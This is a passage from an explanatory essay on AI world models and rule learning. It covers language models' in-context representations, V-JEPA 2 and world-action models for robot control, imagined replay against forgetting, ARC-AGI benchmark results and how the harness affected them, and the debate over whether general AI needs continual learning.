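Success can be just as hard to interpret. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents with a built-in world model that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Several earned high rewards even though their internal predictions soon became inaccurate. In one design trained on images, the researchers removed the parts that had learned from reward, so that it planned using only its predictions. Its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, so the removed parts had been compensating for a poor world model.

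Language models can have the opposite problem, forming an accurate internal representation but failing to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned a random word to each square of a grid and gave models the list of words visited on a long walk around it. The models' internal representations came to match the layout of the grid. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Four open models reached about 40 percent accuracy at best on a 4 × 4 grid. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not their main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success when the words lay along a line, but failed on grids. Gemini was almost perfect when given the coordinates.

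Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, raised accuracy in all nine models they tested by showing them up to 32 solved examples before the question. The examples came from other grids, with the words in different places. In the three models they examined most closely, probes could read the grid equally well with and without the examples, so the map had not improved. But erasing the map from the models' representations did more harm, relative to erasing unrelated information of the same size, when the examples were present. The examples had apparently led the models to use a map they already had.

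Similar failures occur in more practical tasks. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) changed one detail in a record so that the stated policy required an agent to take a different action. Four models, including Qwen3.8-27B, correctly answered every question about the changed records, but in 83 matched cases they changed their action only 22 to 57 percent of the time. The models could already report the new facts, so correcting their picture of the situation would not have fixed their decisions.

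## Models trained to predict the physical world

Anything a language model represents about a room or a board game is a by-product of predicting text. Other models learn by predicting the physical world, usually from video and sometimes also from a robot's actions. Some predict future images, while others predict a compressed representation that leaves out most of what an image contains.

### Images or representations

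Many video models learn by removing noise. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, describe the usual training objective. The software mixes a real future frame y with random noise ε:

y_τ = (1 − τ)y + τε

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict ε − y. Suppose one value in the frame is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2 and the correct output is −1.2. Subtracting half of that output from 0.2 gives back 0.8. To generate a video, the software starts from pure noise, where τ is 1, and removes the noise in steps, using the present frame as a guide. Most systems do this on a lightly compressed frame, and a decoder can then restore the image.

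Much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A model that must reproduce the image has to deal with those details too. In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs is pursuing alternatives to language models, proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to avoid this. An encoder E turns the present image x(t) into a representation. A predictor P combines that with an action a(t) to predict the representation of the next image, and training reduces the difference from what really came next:

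L = | P(E(x(t)), a(t)) − E(x(t+1)) |

When a robot pushes a mug, the encoder can keep the mug's position and drop the reflections on its glaze. But it might also drop something important, such as the position of the handle, and the loss could still be low. For this reason, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defends image reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed representation leaves out, while agreeing that exact pixels should not be the final goal.

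Both designs commonly use transformers, so they differ from language models at least as much in their training data and objective as in their architecture.

### Collapse to a constant answer

A JEPA model can minimize its loss without representing anything about the images. If the encoder and predictor both output (0, 0) for every image, the loss is zero. Researchers call this representational collapse. A model that predicts images cannot collapse this way, because training cannot change the real image it has to match.

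Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, prevent collapse with a second copy of the encoder, which supplies the targets. Its weights θ̄ slowly follow the weights θ of the main encoder:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

With m at 0.99, if a weight in the main encoder moves from 0.50 to 0.60, the same weight in the copy moves only to 0.501. No gradient passes through the copy, so an update can reduce the loss only by improving the prediction, not by moving the target towards it. This helps in practice but doesn't guarantee that training will avoid a constant answer, which would still have zero loss.

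### Planning with a learned model

An agent can use such a model to try out actions before taking them. The agent proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each result is from a goal. It then carries out the best action, looks at the new situation and starts again.

Suppose a model represents a robot's camera image as (0, 0) and an image of the goal as (2, 1). The model predicts that "forward" leads to (2, 0) and "up" leads to (0, 1). The differences from the goal add up to 1 and 2, so the robot moves forward. The gripper slips, and the model represents the new image as (1.5, 0). From there, it predicts (3.5, 0) for "forward" and (1.5, 1) for "up". The differences now add up to 2.5 and 0.5, so the robot moves up. The error in the first prediction did not carry over because the second prediction started from a new image.

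V-JEPA 2 describes each action of a real robot arm with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. Because there are infinitely many possible actions, the software samples 800 at random, keeps the best, samples 800 more around those, and continues for ten rounds.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* points out that an agent's goal is separate from its world model, so the agent can take on a new task without relearning how the world works. An agent can also practise inside its model. In *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that agents could train entirely in simulations that a neural network had learned to generate. DeepMind's MuZero later reached superhuman level in several games without access to their rules, using a model that predicted only what it needed for planning.

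### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, an encoder with a billion weights learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, without any data on actions. The model predicted the representations of hidden parts of each video from the visible parts.

In the second stage, the team froze the encoder, which also removed the risk of collapse, and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The data included the gripper's movements but not the robot's task or whether it succeeded. The team then used the model on arms in two laboratories that were not in the data. The comparison model, Octo, had learned to copy demonstrated actions from over a million recordings and had further training on the same robot dataset.

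| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the advantage with the cup is large.

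In one of the laboratories, the team also planned with Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion weights. Cosmos reached the right position in 80 percent of attempts but never picked up and placed an object. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and compared ten times as many candidates. These results favour predicting representations over generating video, at least for this way of planning. But the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a better adaptation might have performed better.

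V-JEPA 2 also needed considerable help from its developers. To move a cup across a table, the gripper must first go to the cup, which may not make the scene look more like the final image. A planner that looks only one action ahead can't discover that this step is needed, so the developers supplied extra images of the cup in the gripper and the cup near its destination. Planning further ahead is difficult because errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The developers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test of the model's predictions, the action it rated best had the right direction but only about half the right length.

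It is unclear whether more data or a larger model would help most. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that, with architecture and compute held fixed, the diversity of physical experience in the training data sets the limit on how well a system can generalise. In V-JEPA 2, expanding the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six tests of action and object recognition by 1.0 point, while enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion weights added 1.5 points. The tests did not measure how well the model could control a robot in unfamiliar places.

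### Predicting video and actions together

Since 2025, much of the work on robots has moved to world-action models, which predict future observations and the robot's actions together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, by Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), splits the task into two predictions:

p(future video, actions | past) = p(future video | past) × p(actions | past, future video)

DreamZero learns two factors in a single network. The first covers what should happen, such as a hand lifting a cup. The second, called inverse dynamics, covers which movements would make it happen. Zhu likewise treats choosing an action, predicting its effect and inferring an action from its effect as three questions about one joint probability distribution.

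The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, which adapts a vision-language model to output movements directly. Such models can follow the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because they can recognise the singer's picture using knowledge from the web and already know how to move a can. But according to Ye and colleagues, these models fail to untie a shoelace if their robot data doesn't include that skill.

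DreamZero starts from a video generator with 14 billion weights and trains on about 500 hours of people operating a robot remotely. After each short series of movements, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so visual errors do not build up. In new places with new objects, it completed an average of 62.2 percent of the steps in familiar kinds of task, compared with 27.4 percent for the best vision-language-action model. On tasks missing from its training data, such as ironing, the figures were 39.5 and 16.3 percent. Measures of partial progress can overstate how often a robot finishes a task. On a different robot arm, DreamZero made 49 percent progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5 percent of attempts.

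These models can also learn from video without a record of actions. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks raised DreamZero's progress on those tasks from 38.3 to 54.3 percent, though the margins of error were wide.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a world-action model has to predict the future while it acts, or whether the prediction matters only during training. In simulation, they compared two versions that used the same data and started from the same video generator. The part that chooses actions could use the predicted future in only one version.

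| Test | Can use predicted future | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changes in lighting, camera, layout and other conditions | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

A test on familiar tasks alone would have shown almost none of this difference. The model kept almost all of its advantage without generating a finished video, when the team left the future frames as pure noise and ran the video network on them only once. A version trained to work this way ran 3.8 times as fast as the one that generated video. On a real robot, videos of a new task raised the success rate from 2.2 to 87.8 percent.

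This makes the two designs more similar. The network gained the useful knowledge by training on images, but the robot benefited from an internal representation that the network computed as a step toward generating an image. Zhou and colleagues tested only a 5-billion-weight video model without large-scale robot training, so the result may not hold for larger systems.

Training on more suitable video can matter more than model size. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-weight model with extra training on videos of object handling scored 11 points higher than Cosmos3, which has 64 billion weights, on how well its predictions followed instructions. In *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), training on robot video and adapting the network to predict forward in time raised the success rate on a set of long simulated tasks from 68.4 to 97.8 percent.

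The largest of these efforts is GR00T 2, which NVIDIA introduced in November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Huxiu, NVIDIA trained the model on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and 23,500 hours of robot operation. The article reports that increasing the amount of human video raised progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50 to 70 percent. On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40 percent of the time without demonstrations and 95 percent of the time after five demonstrations of each task. Each set of five demonstrations took less than three minutes.

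General-purpose models can now also control robots. 易 reports scores of 74.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the RoboLab-120 benchmark and 64.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the two-armed tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. Astra took 18.56 seconds per step, about 150 times as long as the fast version of GR00T 2. That is too slow to catch a falling cup, but it may be fast enough to sort objects on a table.

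World-action models share V-JEPA 2's sensitivity to camera position. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which they performed better than vision-language-action models under visual noise and changes in lighting and layout, but remained vulnerable to changes in geometry. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the version trained to work with pure noise in place of future frames succeeded 95.8 percent of the time under new lighting and 55.6 percent with the camera moved. A vision-language-action model with extensive robot training succeeded 78.4 percent of the time with the camera moved.

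### Realistic video and physical law

A video can look convincing and still be physically wrong. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that moved steadily, fell or collided. The predictions were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, even with larger models. The generators seemed to imitate the most similar training example, matching colour before size, speed or shape. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a blue square. The transformer trained on planetary orbits had likewise performed well on its training task without learning Newton's law.

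In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed simple physical experiments, gave video generators the beginning of each video, and compared the generated continuation with what had actually happened. The generators' understanding of physics was poor and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

Other evidence from 2025 is more favourable. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Veo 3, a video generator, could do many visual tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. It could outline objects, show how to use a tool or trace a path through a maze when given an image and a written instruction. These results are compatible with the failures, because a video can show a valid path through a maze without getting any speed or force right. Broad visual skill is useful for deciding what a robot should do, but it doesn't ensure that the robot will apply enough force.

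Robots provide a stricter test, since an impossible prediction leads to a failed action. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began when it predicted the wrong video, which the robot followed accurately. Chen reports that existing world-action models often predict incorrect motions in open-ended settings.

A model can also generate images of success alongside actions that fail. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (Govind, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), a model generated whole attempts at a task by repeatedly taking its own predicted images as input. The generated images showed success in 83 percent of attempts, but the accompanying actions succeeded in only 42 percent when run in a simulator. The movements were often not enough to produce what the images showed. DreamZero probably avoids some of this mismatch by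 returning to real images after every few movements.

### Replaying imagined experience

Govind and colleagues generated these attempts in order to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Replay normally requires old training data, which developers often don't have for a robot model that someone else trained. A world-action model can produce substitute data because it generates both images and actions.

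Suppose a robot can put a carrot in a bowl and is about to learn to put it on a plate. The software gives the model the old instruction, "put carrot in bowl", with a real image from the new task. The model predicts actions and a future image, which becomes its next input. It repeats this step until its estimate of its progress indicates that the task is finished. The software makes ten of these imagined demonstrations for each old task and mixes them with real demonstrations of the new one.

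The team measured forgetting as the share of the original success rate that later training destroyed:

forgetting = (success just after learning − success later) / success just after learning

Forgetting is the share of a task's original performance that is lost, so a fall from 80 to 20 percent is scored as 75 percent. In one set of simulated tasks, average forgetting was 82.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.5 percent with elastic weight consolidation, 26.1 percent with imagined replay and 4.8 percent with replay of real demonstrations. Imagined replay was less effective on a second set, where forgetting was about 40 percent. A third set tested different arrangements of objects. For this set, the researchers had to start imagined replay from images containing the old objects, because the model could not reliably generate scenes of handling objects that were missing from the starting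 image.

On a real robot arm that learned three tasks with a carrot and an eggplant, imagined replay reduced forgetting from 96.3 to 60.5 percent. It also raised average success on each task just after learning it from 50 to 80 percent, perhaps because the first model had trained on only one task and the imagined attempts added variety. But the imagined images became less accurate with every new task, and forgetting increased as their accuracy fell. A robot that learned dozens of tasks this way would be training on increasingly inaccurate images of its earlier tasks.

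## Whether models can abstract a rule from a few examples

GR00T 2 learned new robot tasks from five demonstrations each, but only after training on more than 400,000 hours of video and robot operation. Its success rate alone isn't enough to determine how much of its performance came from that training and how much from an ability to learn quickly. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed separating the two by distinguishing skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a task, and developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) summarises Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. If one student scores 90 percent after five worked examples and another needs 5,000 to reach the same score, they are equally skilled,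 but the first learned far more efficiently.

Chollet designed ARC, the set of coloured-grid puzzles that Continual-ARC builds on, to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new input. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count and how shapes relate in space.

### Two rules for one puzzle

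Here is a small puzzle in the same style. Language models usually receive the colours as numbers, shown in brackets.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, yellow, orange (2 4 7) | yellow (4) |
| Example 2 | green, green, grey, light blue, light blue (3 3 5 8 8) | grey (5) |
| Test | orange, red, yellow (7 2 4) | ? |

Most people would say the output is the middle colour, so the answer is red. But another rule also fits both examples: find the numbers that occur least often and output the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. In the first example, every number occurs once and the second smallest is 4. In the second, only 5 occurs once. On the test, this rule gives 4, or yellow.

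Claude Sonnet 4 gave this odd rule for a similar puzzle in an experiment reported in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), where the rule happened to produce the right answer. The examples fit both rules, but ARC assumes that a solver will prefer a simple rule about objects and positions to a complicated one.

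### From examples to unfamiliar games

On ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, language models took four years to go from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times the compute. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly competition based on these tests, says that people with no prior training can solve all of them. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 percent on the first set and 95.8 percent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

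ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, gives no examples. It puts an agent in a turn-based game on a grid without telling it the rules or the goal. For example, one action might move a blue square, and the level might end when the square reaches a blue tile. The agent has to discover both facts by acting. Because it must explore, guess the goal and plan as well as find the rules, a low score can have several causes.

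The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent. A score near 100 percent is therefore well above average human performance.

### How the harness changed the scores

The news outlet The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

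OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. If the model worked out on its tenth move that yellow tiles open doors, it might have to work this out again on the eleventh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

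OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI does not give separate scores showing how much each change contributed.

The Decoder described this as beating the 30.2 percent that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier, but the comparison seems too favourable to OpenAI, whose score came from the public games, while Opus 5's seems to come from unpublished ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the unpublished ones, so the public games were evidently easier for it. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

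ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, now reports results from two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps between the two for later models.

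| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Fable at 97.7 percent without naming the harness, but the figure is too high to be Fable's standard score. It also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent.

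More reasoning per move made the test cheaper. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best result with the standard harness cost about $26,000 at the maximum reasoning setting. At the medium setting, Astra scored only 38.6 percent and the test cost $48,000, because it needed more actions, each requiring another call to the model. Its best result with the adapter cost $19,000.

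### Memory and abstraction

OpenAI's experiment kept the model and the games the same, so the gain came from what the model could retain between moves. A low score with the official harness was therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could not work out rules. That same month, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where all the examples stay in the input, so a solver doesn't have to remember earlier moves.

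But preserving a model's reasoning doesn't help if the model never found the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3 percent with its reasoning preserved. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with similar memory, on games that were probably harder. Most of the improvement must have come from the model itself. Astra could be better at finding rules, exploring or planning, and we can't tell which from the score.

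Another way to give a model a memory, besides preserving its reasoning, is to store everything it has seen and done and let it search that record with code. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's main paper prize for such a system. In all these cases, the test measures learning within a single game, not the lasting improvement over many games or tasks that EBR-bench and Continual-ARC examine.

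### Whether models find the intended rule

Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to state their rule along with each answer. The 480 problems came from ConceptARC, a simpler variant of ARC organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The researchers judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. The results below are from runs in which the models could use Python.

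| Model | Correct answers, text | Share of those without the intended rule | Correct answers, images | Intended rule found, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw only images, answered 73 percent correctly, and about 7 percent of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. So o3 was slightly more accurate than people when it received text, but found the intended rule less reliably. With images, accuracy understated the models' ability to abstract rules. They often found the right rule but failed to produce the right grid, partly because they got its size wrong.

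The comparison with people has weaknesses. People weren't given the numbers, and might also have used numerical shortcuts if they had been. For about 19 percent of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. A model's stated rule may also differ from how it solved the puzzle, although the rule matched the answer in over 90 percent of the cases the team checked.

A preliminary test by the same team suggests that models rely too much on the standard format. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0, which doesn't change the logic of the puzzles. GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from about 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A model that had learned to treat the digits as arbitrary labels should have done equally well with symbols, unless they were harder for it to read.

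### Similar tests on newer models

*PotARCin* comes closest to repeating this work on models from 2026. It replaces human judgement of rules with five automatic tests of the same rule. For the middle-colour puzzle, a model would have to

- write a program that outputs the middle colour;
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
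- find an input that would produce a given output.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models solved 63 to 89 percent of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8 percent.

Part of this drop follows from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 80 percent chance of passing each would pass all five only 33 percent of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell ran most of the models at low reasoning settings and did not measure how often people would pass all five. The scores therefore show that the usual test misses many failures, but they don't measure how far the models fall short of people.

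Some of those failures occurred after the model had found the right rule. It could write a correct program and then accept a pair that the program would reject. The agents that reported changed records correctly but still took the wrong action failed in a similar way.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tested, got 63.5 percent of the individual answers right. It solved at least one test input in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent. If the model had either fully understood each rule or missed it altogether, these two figures would have been much closer. It was best at spatial ideas such as "centre" and worst at counting, comparing and ordering objects.

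The team also trained a network with only 18 million weights on the puzzles' examples. It solved all ten test inputs in 2 percent of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and in 58 percent when trained on 24. It could represent many of the rules but needed more examples to learn them, which makes it inefficient in Chollet's sense.

Qwen tended to represent puzzles similarly when they shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even if their rules and layouts differed. In the middle layers, a puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in 73.4 percent of comparisons (chance is 50 percent). Matching the puzzles for visual similarity reduced this only to 71.6 percent. This is some evidence of an abstraction that spans many rules, but Mondorf and colleagues did not change the representations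 to test whether Qwen uses them.

These experiments did not include GPT-6 or its rivals. The newest models might find the intended rules much more reliably, but their near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 cannot show whether they do, because those tests score only the final grid.

### What a high score establishes

ARC-AGI-2 quickly became solvable, even on modest hardware. In the 2026 competition, whose results were announced on December 4, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, according to Faisal, compared with 24.03 percent for the 2025 winner. Three other teams passed 85 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

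A system can still practise the puzzle format when the test puzzles are hidden to prevent it from memorising the answers. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Very small networks can also do surprisingly well after specialised training. ARC Prize describes one with about 7 million weights that scored around 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal mentions another with 76 million weights that scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Neither is a general-purpose system, so a moderate score can reflect skill at ARC and little else. Targeted training explains GPT-6.2's results less fully, since it does well on all three tests, though OpenAI could have trained it on similar games.

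Some success also comes from search. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network that tries many possible rules and keeps those that describe the examples most compactly. It solved 13.33 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle. Chollet's definition takes into account a solver's experience of the task but not how many ideas it considers, so search is a legitimate way to find a rule. But a system that must try thousands of rules may fail on problems where there are too many to try.

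Many of the best systems combine search with code written by the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose agents write and test programs for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents try a few actions at a time and record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. The system does not train weights on the games it is tested on. It scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. A program that reproduces every example is better evidence of a rule than a correct grid alone, because anyone can run it on new cases. The program can still implement the wrong rule, such as "second smallest of the rarest numbers".

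The games provide the strongest evidence of efficient learning. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and that it worked out compact logical rules for unfamiliar games and used them to plan. Since a player learns about a game by acting in it, counting actions comes close to measuring efficiency as Chollet defined it. A false rule is harder to keep in a game than in a puzzle, because the player can see the mistake when an action doesn't have the predicted effect.

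The count leaves out the computation behind each action and everything the model learned beforehand, though human players also bring years of experience. According to OpenAI, the harness gives the model each frame as text, so the scores do not show whether models have overcome the difficulty with images that Beger and colleagues found. Every game also has rules that somebody designed for players to discover. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

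## Does general AI need these two ingredients?

People who say that general AI needs continual learning or a grounded world model may be making any of three claims: that current models lack the ability, that general AI requires it, or that only a new architecture can supply it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Early language models could not process images, and a system that cannot see will fail at many jobs, but developers enabled the same transformers to process images by adding an encoder and training them further. Someone could likewise be right that models learn too little after release and that this matters, but wrong that transformers must be replaced.

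### What counts as general AI

Whether general AI needs an ability depends on how general AI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores AI on ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, with 10 points for each. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling the name of someone the user met yesterday or applying a format agreed earlier in the week.

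By this definition, general AI needs continual learning, because a system that retains nothing can score at most 90. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that even 90 would be too high for such a system. The total also depends heavily on the kind of average used. If we multiplied GPT-5's ten scores and took the tenth root, instead of adding them, its total would be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a single total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

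They also regard long inputs and document search as "capability contortions" that hide the lack of a real memory, and suggest a module that keeps adjusting the weights. But their examples only test what a system remembers, so one with good enough notes might pass without changing its weights.

Their definition leaves out physical skills. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that any complete definition must include tasks such as repairing a car or untying a knot. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses an economic standard, the ability to completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

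| General AI must | Continual learning | World model tied to perception and action |
|---|---|---|
| Match an educated adult's cognition (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Needed for a tenth of the score | Needed for sight and hearing, but not for movement |
| Automate 95 percent of knowledge work (Patel) | Needed if jobs depend on what workers learn in them | Needed mainly for using a computer |
| Solve physical problems too (The Gradient) | Needed if new places and objects require lasting adjustments | Needed |

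Some people use looser standards. Latent Space reports that "Greg", presumably OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said general AI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By that standard, general AI evidently doesn't require weights that change after release.

### Learning on the job

Patel's case for continual learning starts with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains many such small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved. Employers value people because people can learn these tasks from a few comments and their own experience.

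Patel also notes that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, and argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills themselves. One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools, but not for knowledge specific to one company.

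Others doubt that the lack of continual learning is much of an obstacle. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in August 2025 that developers could get something close to it by giving models more context and computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier. Amodei expected general skills from pretraining and reinforcement learning to provide most of what is needed, and pointed out that a million tokens of input can hold days or weeks of human learning. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, saying that long inputs do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

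A reader commenting on Patel's essay argues that copies of a model might, as a group, learn a new job faster than people do, even if each copy needed a thousand times as much data as a person. Tens of thousands of copies could gather the data together, build their own training environments and update the shared model. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

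Patel has since changed his forecast. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, and found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could invent it. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because of its progress in fields such as mathematics, where answers can be checked (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). But less than two weeks later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still said that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. The main change was in how fast he expected AI research to go.

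In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, but that this will not make them "dramatically different in nature".

### A world too big to learn once

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more theoretical argument in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast. They set out the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore store only rough approximations of the world, and it does best when it keeps adjusting them to the part it is in.

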